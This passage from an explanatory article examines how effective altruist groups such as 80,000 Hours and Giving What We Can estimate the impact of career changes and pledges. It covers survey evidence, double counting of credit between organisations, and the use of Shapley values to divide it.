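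The way staff chose cases probably contributed. In *How do you decide who to advise?*, a staff member said that the impact survey gets more than 1,000 answers a year, and that the team follows up only on the cases where 80,000 Hours seems to have affected someone's career most. Choosing the most impressive stories also tends to select those in which someone has overestimated the organisation's role.

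### Years of labour and survey criteria

In 2019 the organisation replaced points with two other measures. For the cases that seem to matter most, staff estimate discounted impact-adjusted peak years (DIPY). One DIPY is roughly a year of extra work on a top problem, adjusted for its impact. Staff base these rough estimates on a case study of each person, for which they often interview the person and others who can judge the work.

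A staff member who used to run the evaluations called this the closest thing to a satisfactory single metric, but listed serious defects. The estimates take hundreds of hours and lag by years. Raters often disagree with one another and with their own earlier ratings. 80,000 Hours staff usually ask the questions themselves, so people may give the answers they think staff want to hear (social-desirability bias). The organisation once had a third party do the interviews for this reason. It can't publish the case studies, so outsiders can't rework the estimates as Grilo reworked those of Giving What We Can.

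Criteria-based plan changes are quicker to assess and cover more people. In the 2022 user survey, 1,021 respondents said that 80,000 Hours had increased their impact. Staff counted 266 of them as criteria-based plan changes, meaning that they had taken a different job or graduate course and had at least a 30% chance of not doing so without 80,000 Hours. If all 266 had only just met this low threshold, 80,000 Hours would have caused about 80 of the changes. Staff judged 19 of the cases to be the most impressive and 69 to be moderately impressive, and the other two thirds were neither.

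In its 2020 annual review, 80,000 Hours used the new measures to report a net gain of 11 top plan changes and 188 criteria-based ones. It thought it had produced fewer changes in 2018 and in 2019 than in 2017, despite a higher budget. Its leading explanation was that fast growth between 2015 and 2017 had reached a new audience and brought a one-off gain from the easiest recruits. Such a slowdown would be expected if growth followed an S-curve. Staff expected future plan changes to grow in line with staff numbers or slightly more slowly.

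### What a career change costs and what it is worth

In a 2016 appeal to donors, 80,000 Hours estimated that each point cost about £500 and was worth £7,500, based on the value of a pledge, and claimed a multiplier of at least 15 at the margin. A critic commented that the organisation counted a gain when someone left direct work to earn money for charity, and also when someone did the reverse. Both can be gains only if each person moves to what they do best. The reply was that most people had come from ordinary careers, and that staff might not count a move between two good options at all. In a sample of people who reported changes in 2016, 74% were not already involved in the movement, which supports the first part of the reply. The reply is weaker for the few top cases, because *Our mistakes* found that staff had been too optimistic, especially about people who already had ties to the movement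 and might have changed careers with other help.

Staff later switched to "donor dollars", where one donor dollar is roughly the value of $1 given to the EA Long-Term Fund, which makes grants aimed at the long-term future. They valued an average change rated 1 at $7,000. When they asked donors and researchers what it was worth to get someone into a role rated 100 several years sooner, they were usually given figures between $1 million and $3 million. If the movement has more money than it can use well, each extra dollar does less good, so a career is worth more donor dollars even if it does no more good than before.

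80,000 Hours had spent $3.2 million and 27 years of full-time staff work by the end of 2018. It estimated that every 100 points took $45,000 and 0.45 years of work, but the dollar figure is based on the proposed weights and the time figure on the original ones. Under the original weights, 100 points cost about $54,000.

Either sum is tiny compared with $1 million. But the staff could have done other valuable work, and they regarded this as their largest cost. They thought the median change rated 100 brought at least a year of extra labour about as effective as their own, more than twice the 0.45 years of staff work it took. Cotra's factor of two removes most of that margin. If it applies to every point, the equivalent of one such change took 0.9 years of staff work and about $110,000. Valuing a year of staff work at the same $1 million brings the total cost to roughly $1 million, so 80,000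 Hours would have about broken even on the lower valuation. The true return may be higher, because this leaves out unreported changes and the later effects of work already done. Staff estimated that the website and community would keep producing about 1,000 points a year even after deep cuts.

Returns on the next dollar are even less certain. The all-time cost per point rose by 27% in 2018, after falling for four years. 80,000 Hours did not think this showed diminishing returns, because spending had nearly doubled and had gone into programmes that take years to produce results. It estimated that an additional adviser, with the supporting staff needed to find suitable applicants, would cost about $350,000 a year and eventually produce between 300 and 3,000 points.

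### How much is a recent hire worth?

In surveys in 2017 and 2018, the median leader at effective altruist organisations said they would give up several hundred thousand dollars in donations to keep a recent junior hire, and millions to keep a senior one. These answers seemed to confirm that staff were very valuable, but critics asked why the organisations were then hiring slowly and turning away applicants who looked qualified.

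The question was about people who had already been hired and had succeeded. By then the organisation has paid for the search and much of the training. If, for illustration, a successful hire is worth $1 million, half of hires succeed, and finding and training each hire takes $400,000 of senior staff time, then the next hire is worth only $100,000. The answers also depend on how much an organisation needs money, since one that has no good use for more donations will give up a lot of them to keep almost anyone.

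The survey's designer came to think that the wording was probably a mistake, but still considered the figures most relevant to someone choosing between a job offer and earning to give. A reader objected that the costs of training and building trust still lie ahead when an offer is made. The designer replied that an employer has already paid about half the costs of hiring by then, and that donations that fund new hires incur the same costs. The reader pointed out that donations can also go to higher salaries or to other groups. 80,000 Hours concluded that it should have been more sceptical of the figures and stopped using them to price its staff's time.

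### Results since 2023 and the turn to AI

80,000 Hours (2025) does not estimate its total impact in its review of 2023 to mid-2025, and most of the review's figures measure activity. The organisation was not raising money at the time and chose to publish a short review, which it described as more positively framed than a fuller one would have been.

| | 2022 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $6.7m | $10.4m | +56% |
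| Newsletter subscribers | 279,037 | 562,535 | +102% |
| Hours spent with its content | 445,955 | 578,733 | +30% |
| Advising calls | 1,423 | 1,317 | −7% |

A reader of the forum summary by 80,000 Hours (2025) divided total spending by hours and got $14.90 per hour in 2022 and $18.00 in 2024. These figures overstate the cost of the content because total spending also covers advising and job placement.

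Between 2023 and mid-2025, 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media ads and sponsored YouTube videos. Results generally met or exceeded expectations until an internal impact analysis in 2025 suggested that the ads were not attracting its most promising users as cheaply as it wanted. 80,000 Hours then decided to cut marketing spending from about $3 million a year to about $1 million. If most of the value comes from a few people, a campaign can double the number of subscribers while reaching hardly any of them.

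Placements are closer to what the organisation wants to achieve. Staff know of 142 people who found jobs or other opportunities through its job board in 2024, and think the true number could be up to three times as high. Its headhunting service, which sends employers lists of candidates, produced 15 cases in the first half of 2025 in which someone took a role that otherwise probably wouldn't have been filled. In each case the employer had not been considering the person, who had not applied by another route. This makes it likely that 80,000 Hours caused the hire, but it is weaker evidence that the job would have stayed empty. If someone else would have taken it, the gain is only the difference between the two candidates.

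80,000 Hours' idea of a good plan change has shifted. 80,000 Hours (2025) announced that it would put its active effort into helping people make the transition to AGI go well, because it thought AGI plausible by 2030. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but its 2020 review counted it as a mistake that readers thought it was more focused on AI than it was. Staff now ask how much each project helps AI go better. A move into malaria research may still be a good plan change by the 2015 definition, but it does little for the organisation's new aim.

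In the older totals, all of the changes rated 100 and most of those rated 10 were already in global catastrophic risks or movement building, so a donor who cares only about global health should discount most of the points. 80,000 Hours paused headhunting in 2021 because early data suggested that advising was more cost-effective. It restarted headhunting in 2023, partly because it had come to expect AGI sooner and headhunting has an effect more quickly.

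A commenter feared that newer careers services could not replace one that had built up trust over thirteen years of work, and wanted the AI project to have a separate name. Staff replied that they were deciding how to use their existing people and website, which did not reflect the urgency they felt. They admitted that the narrower focus might lose them part of their traditional audience, which might even reduce their effect on AI.

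### Recruits who do little good, or harm

Surveys of people who changed careers provide little information about those who tried and failed. *advice to pivot into ai safety is likely miscalibrated*, a forum post about organisations such as 80,000 Hours, argues that someone who cares a lot about having a direct impact can rationally attempt a move that will probably fail. People whose attempts fail still lose earnings and whatever good they were doing in their old jobs.

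Some recruits may do harm. In 2018 staff began recording negative plan changes, and by the end of that year they had found four rated −1 and one rated −10. They thought there were probably more, and added a survey question about ways they had made people's careers worse. *Our mistakes* describes a call in which an adviser was too relaxed about the risks of some biological research. The person went on to publish work they later regretted because it may help lay the groundwork for dangerous technologies. The website had also presented Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of FTX, as a good example of earning to give. A career like his would have earned a very high rating until November 2022 and a very negative one afterwards.

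The danger is greater when recruiting has larger effects. An organiser of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, argued that people who found organisations and build up the field deserve more credit because they multiply the recruitment, training and placement of others. On this view, the AI safety field needs such people, as well as individual hires, to grow 10 to 100 times larger in eight years. That requires growth of 33% to 78% a year, whereas the wider movement's growth had slowed to about 10% a year by 2018–2020.

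The reply came from someone who had spent much of 2018–2020 helping the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, recruit at workshops, in the same hope of multiplying their effect. The recruiter's most obvious success was a participant who arrived with little interest in AI safety and left saying they had decided to work on it. A few months later the participant quit their job and joined OpenAI to make AI more capable rather than safer, and was still doing so when the recruiter wrote. The recruiter guessed that the workshops had done some good overall, and thought that if they had failed, it was more by achieving little than by doing harm. But a recruiter knows little about the people whose careers they change, and the people who are easiest to persuade may also be the easiest to confuse.

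The MATS organiser answered that only about 2% of the programme's alumni work on AI capabilities at leading companies, while 80% work on safety. On those figures, the two groups would cancel out only if each capabilities worker did forty times as much harm as a safety worker does good. The result depends on how one judges the 22% of alumni who do safety work at for-profit companies. The organiser thought their work was good on the whole but accepted that others might see it as cover for the companies. If it does as much harm as capabilities work, 24% of alumni are doing harm and 58% are doing good. The two groups would then cancel out if each harmful recruit did about 2.4 times as much harm as a useful one does good.

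## Who gets the credit: entry surveys, double counting and Shapley values

Few people come to effective altruism through a single organisation. Someone might hear of it from a friend, read 80,000 Hours' career advice, sign Giving What We Can's pledge and then donate to a charity that GiveWell recommends. All three organisations can estimate their own effect correctly and still count the same donation.

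### What members say brought them in

The research organisation Rethink Priorities regularly surveys the movement. Its 2024 EA Survey asked respondents where they had first heard of effective altruism (one answer allowed) and which of a list of factors had been important for getting involved (any number allowed). Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports a sample of roughly 1,850 for another part of the same survey. People had most often first heard of effective altruism from personal contacts (17.9%), followed by 80,000 Hours (15.8%) and books, articles or blog posts (12.7%). For the same question, *EA Survey 2022* reported 22.6% for personal contacts and 13.5% for 80,000 Hours. Asked what had been important for getting involved, 59.2% of the 2024 respondents chose 80,000 Hours, 45% personal contacts, 34.2% GiveWell and 30.6% a local or university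 group. Respondents who chose at least one factor chose 3.7 on average.

80,000 Hours lists this result among its successes in its review of 2023 to mid-2025. However, 18.5% of respondents had reached the survey through 80,000 Hours. Without them, its share for getting people involved falls from 59.2% to 53.2%, which is still the highest. Its share for where people first heard of effective altruism falls from 15.8% to 11.5%, which moves it down to third place.

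Rethink Priorities also sorted 1,196 written answers by whether outreach played a part in how people first encountered the movement. In 31% of cases someone was actively promoting it, for example through an advertisement or a student group. In another 24% the person found a book or website that members had made, and in 45% neither applied. Some of that 45% may still have depended on earlier movement building, for example if they heard about the movement from a friend who had joined through a student group.

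In late 2020 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) surveyed a much narrower group to learn what had influenced people doing or considering longtermist work, which aims to improve the far future, mainly by reducing risks from AI and pandemics. It invited 242 people whose careers it and its advisers considered especially promising, and 217 completed a questionnaire that took perhaps three hours. Some of the advisers worked at organisations the survey covered. One open question read "Tell us about how you first learned about EA/EA-adjacent ideas." Staff sorted the answers by hand and gave about 15% of respondents more than one source. They found that 36% of first encounters involved someone the respondent knew, though no one person had introduced more than two respondents.

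The survey also asked what had most increased respondents' expected impact. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* reports that, across 34 listed influences, organisations received 60–70% of the credit, books and other writing 20–30%, and groups and discussion platforms 10–20%. The leading influences included 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism (which runs conferences and supports local groups), and the writings of Peter Singer and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Another question asked about each respondent's few largest influences and also let them credit particular people. On that question, organisations received only about 40% of the credit and individuals about 30%. The questions differed in other ways too, but any division of credit depends on which influences respondents can credit.

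Rose warned that these are mostly success stories. People who lost interest or were put off are largely missing, so an influence that attracted ten people and drove away twenty could still score well. Respondents' lists also can't show what each influence contributed. A respondent who names a friend and 80,000 Hours may have needed both, or either might have been enough. In the 2024 survey, 61% of highly engaged members named personal contacts as important, compared with 27% of less engaged members, but more involved people also meet more members.

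### Claims that add up to more than the gift

Suppose a donor gives $1,000 but would have given nothing if either of two organisations, A and B, had not existed. Each organisation then has a counterfactual impact of $1,000, so together they can claim $2,000. If each spends $600, each looks worth funding, with a giving multiplier of about 1.7, but together they spend $1,200 to raise $1,000.

Joey Savoie (2018), in *Triple counting impact in EA*, warned that the movement could be making this mistake on a large scale. He gave the example of a donor who discovers effective altruism through the charity Charity Science, signs pledges with both Giving What We Can and The Life You Can Save, and donates $1,000 through GiveWell. If each of the four organisations spends $500 and claims the whole donation, each reports raising $2 for every $1 spent, although together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000.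 Savoie compared this to the World Health Organization in the 1990s, where different teams estimated deaths from different diseases. In one poorer country, their figures for malaria, diarrhoea, tuberculosis and measles added up to more than the total number of deaths.

If each death has a single listed cause, the figures for different diseases can't properly add up to more than the total number of deaths, but counterfactual impacts can add up to more than the total impact. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* argues that when several organisations are all necessary, each one's impact is as large as the whole group's. A's impact is the difference between the actual world and one that lacks only A, and B's is calculated the same way. The pair's impact is the difference between the actual world and one that lacks both. All three figures are correctly $1,000, but it is a mistake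 to add A's to B's.

Savoie's warning still applies to donors who fund one organisation at a time. A commenter on the post imagined Anna and Bob, who have $600 each. They can give directly to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, or each can fund one of two outreach groups, both of which are needed to persuade another donor to give the foundation $1,000. If Anna knows that Bob will fund one group, she can raise $1,000 for the foundation by funding the other, instead of giving it $600. But if they decide together, they should both give directly, because the foundation then receives $1,200 instead of $1,000.

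In another comment, a member of 80,000 Hours' staff explained how a donor could handle such cases. If B will do its work whatever happens, the donor should fund A. If B will work only when A does, the donor should fund neither. A donor large enough to fund both should judge them as a pair. The commenter thought that two organisations are rarely both wholly necessary, and said that 80,000 Hours rarely claimed more than 30% of the impact of a career change and usually assumed it had brought the change forward by six months to four years. Limiting claims in this way reduces double counting but doesn't rule it out, since four organisations each claiming 30% of the same career change would still claim 120% in total.

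Percentages of credit can also be hard to interpret. A commenter from Founders Pledge had asked policy groups how much credit they deserved for a change in the law, but didn't know what answers such as 40% meant. Asking when the law would have changed without the group worked better, though it was still a very difficult question.

For example, 80,000 Hours counted pledges that people took because of it towards its points for career changes, and Giving What We Can counts the gifts that follow from the same pledges. In 80,000 Hours' 2022 user survey, 35% of respondents said that Giving What We Can had influenced their career plans, according to a summary by 80,000 Hours. The two organisations' combined claims can be too high, because a pledger who needed both can truthfully tell each one that they would have given nothing without it, and both will then count the gifts. The combined claims can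 also be too low, because neither organisation will count the gifts of a pledger who would have pledged with either one alone and truthfully tells each that it made no difference.

Savoie wanted organisations to publish their methods, make them more alike and submit to outside evaluation. One commenter proposed a shared, anonymous database of donations. That would show when two organisations were claiming credit for the same donation, but not how much credit each should get.

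### Dividing the gift

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides a joint result so that the shares add up to the total. It imagines the contributors arriving one at a time, credits each with whatever its arrival adds, and averages over every possible order of arrival. For contributor i, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

n is the number of contributors, S is any group of them without i (including the empty group), |S| is that group's size, and v(S) is what the group would achieve alone. The sum covers every such group. The last bracket is what i adds to the group, and the fraction is the share of possible arrival orders in which exactly that group comes before i.

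Two organisations can arrive in only two orders. If both are necessary, the first to arrive adds nothing and the second adds $1,000. If either is enough, the first adds $1,000 and the second adds nothing. Each organisation comes first in one order and second in the other, so its average contribution is $500 in both cases.

| | Both are necessary | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Moved by A alone, or by B alone | $0 | $1,000 |
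| Moved by A and B together | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Counterfactual impact of each | $1,000 | $0 |
| Sum of counterfactual impacts | $2,000 | $0 |
| Shapley value of each | $500 | $500 |
| Best choice if each costs $600 | Fund neither | Fund one |

*Shapley values* (Sempere 2019) recommended the rule to effective altruists as a replacement for counterfactual impact. Its shares always sum to the total, contributors who play the same part get the same share, and someone who never adds anything gets nothing. Nobody can gain credit by waiting until others have committed and then claiming the decisive contribution. Sempere illustrated redundancy with calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented at about the same time. Either would have done it without the other, so neither had any counterfactual impact, but the Shapley value gives each half the credit.

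Shapley shares need not be equal. If a charity has one vacancy, worth 100 units, and three equally qualified applicants who would otherwise be idle, the Shapley value is 75 for the charity and 8.3 for each applicant. The counterfactual value is 100 for the charity and zero for each applicant. An adviser who sends another qualified applicant to a vacancy that already has several therefore achieves little on either measure.

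Sempere's main argument was that counterfactual reasoning can lead donors to choose a worse plan than Shapley values would. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Project P costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good, while projects Q and R cost $1,000 each and produce 10 units each. If they fund P together, each has a counterfactual impact of 15, which looks better than the 10 each would get from funding Q and R separately. But funding Q and R produces more good in total, 20 units. Each donor's Shapley value is also higher under that plan, at 10 rather than 7.5. However, counterfactual reasoning leads to P only if each expects the other to choose it. If Alice expects Bob to fund R, her $1,000 would achieve nothing at P and 10 units at Q.

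Toby Ord objected to using the rule when the other person's decision is already fixed. If Bob has paid his $1,000 to P, Alice can add 15 units by completing P or 10 by funding Q. Comparing her Shapley value of 7.5 with 10 would lead her to choose Q, which adds 5 fewer units. Ord suggested treating settled decisions as background and dividing credit only among people whose decisions are still open. Another commenter replied that the Shapley value, correctly applied, already does this. On either view, once only Alice's choice is open, her Shapley value equals her counterfactual impact. The same holds for a donor considering A when B will exist regardless. The donation adds $1,000 if both A and B are necessary and nothing if either is enough.

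It can be hard to tell whose decisions could still change. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* argues that the movement is now large enough for other funders to adjust their budgets in response to its choices, so it can't treat their spending as fixed. In the post's example, three teams are developing vaccines, each with an independent 50% chance of success. Each team has a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed. If success is worth three times what a team costs, a team that counts only those cases will calculate an expected return of less than 40 cents on the dollar. All three might then give up, although a single team working alone would have had an expected return of $1.50 on the dollar.

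A commenter answered that the 12.5% figure holds only if the other two teams are certain to go ahead, and that teams with the same goals could agree on how many should. The commenter also gave an example in which the Shapley value misleads. If a vaccine is worth 8 units and each team costs 2, one or two teams produce a net gain of 2, and three produce a net gain of 1. With three possible teams, each has a Shapley value of a third of a unit after costs. Because this is positive, all three go ahead, even though the third costs more than it adds. Grilo replied that a positive value shows only that taking part is better than doing nothing, and that the teams should compare taking part with their other options.

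The table above has the same weakness. A fair division of past credit doesn't tell a funder how many organisations to pay for. If each organisation costs $600, a funder who compares that with its Shapley value of $500 would close both, which is right if both are necessary but wrong if either is enough. If each costs $400, the funder would keep both, even if one would be enough.

The Shapley value also depends on who counts as a contributor. A's share of the $1,000 gift falls from $500 to $333 if the donor counts as a third necessary party, or if B is really two organisations that are both needed. The effect is larger in Sempere's invented example of a vaccination campaign, where a charity's reminders lead to 500,000 extra vaccinations. With the government counted as one contributor, the charity gets credit for 250,000 of them, at $0.40 each. With the government split into ten necessary agencies,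 the charity's credit falls to about 45,000 and its cost per credited vaccination rises to $2.20. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism* calls the Shapley value "indisputably correct" but accepts in a footnote that someone must first decide how to group the contributors. *Shapley values: an introductory example* says, more cautiously, that no way of assigning credit is mathematically correct.

Calculating Shapley values also requires information that surveys don't collect. For a pledger with four influences, the formula needs an estimate of how much they would have given under each of the 16 possible combinations of those influences, including none. Giving What We Can's survey covers only one of these hypothetical combinations, the one in which only Giving What We Can is missing.

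### Giving What We Can's rule

Whitfield counts gifts in full, even when they also depended on GiveWell, to give Giving What We Can the right incentive, not to divide the credit correctly. Suppose GiveWell's research already exists and Giving What We Can must spend $600 to win a donor who gives $1,000. If it counted only its Shapley value of $500, it would pass up a donor worth pursuing. Counting the full gift gives the right answer here because GiveWell's research exists either way, but a funder deciding whether to pay for both organisations would need to compare the gift with their combined cost.

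Whitfield divides the value of a pledge between winning it and sustaining it. Under guidance for 2025, Giving What We Can or a partner organisation counts $10,000 of a 10% Pledge's $15,000 value for winning it. Giving What We Can counts the other $5,000, spread over the life of the pledge, for sustaining it with charity recommendations, a donation platform and a page where pledgers track their giving. The guidance splits the value of a Trial Pledge, then $2,000, evenly between winning and sustaining it. Whitfield called these figures subjective and chose them partly because they are easy to use. About 85% of the pledgers who said Giving What We Can had influenced their giving listed the pledge as a factor, which is some support for assigning most of the credit to the pledge itself.

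The division for the 10% Pledge equals the Shapley value if a pledge with no further support would still produce $5,000. Winning the pledge would then add $5,000 if counted before the support and $15,000 if counted after it, an average of $10,000. On that assumption, ending all support would lose $10,000 per pledge. This is twice the $5,000 that the guidance credits to support, so the credited amount would be the wrong figure for deciding whether to cut it.

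The split prevents organisations from counting the same gifts twice at different times. Without it, a partner could claim $15,000 on the day someone signs, and Giving What We Can could claim the same donations again as they arrive. The split does not divide credit between organisations that were both needed at the same stage. If a partner's campaign and an article by 80,000 Hours were both necessary to win the pledge, each could claim the $10,000 for winning it. With the $5,000 for sustaining it, the claims would total $25,000 for a pledge worth $15,000. GiveWell could also count the donations that follow its recommendations, and Whitfield acknowledged that the guidance leaves this overlap in place.
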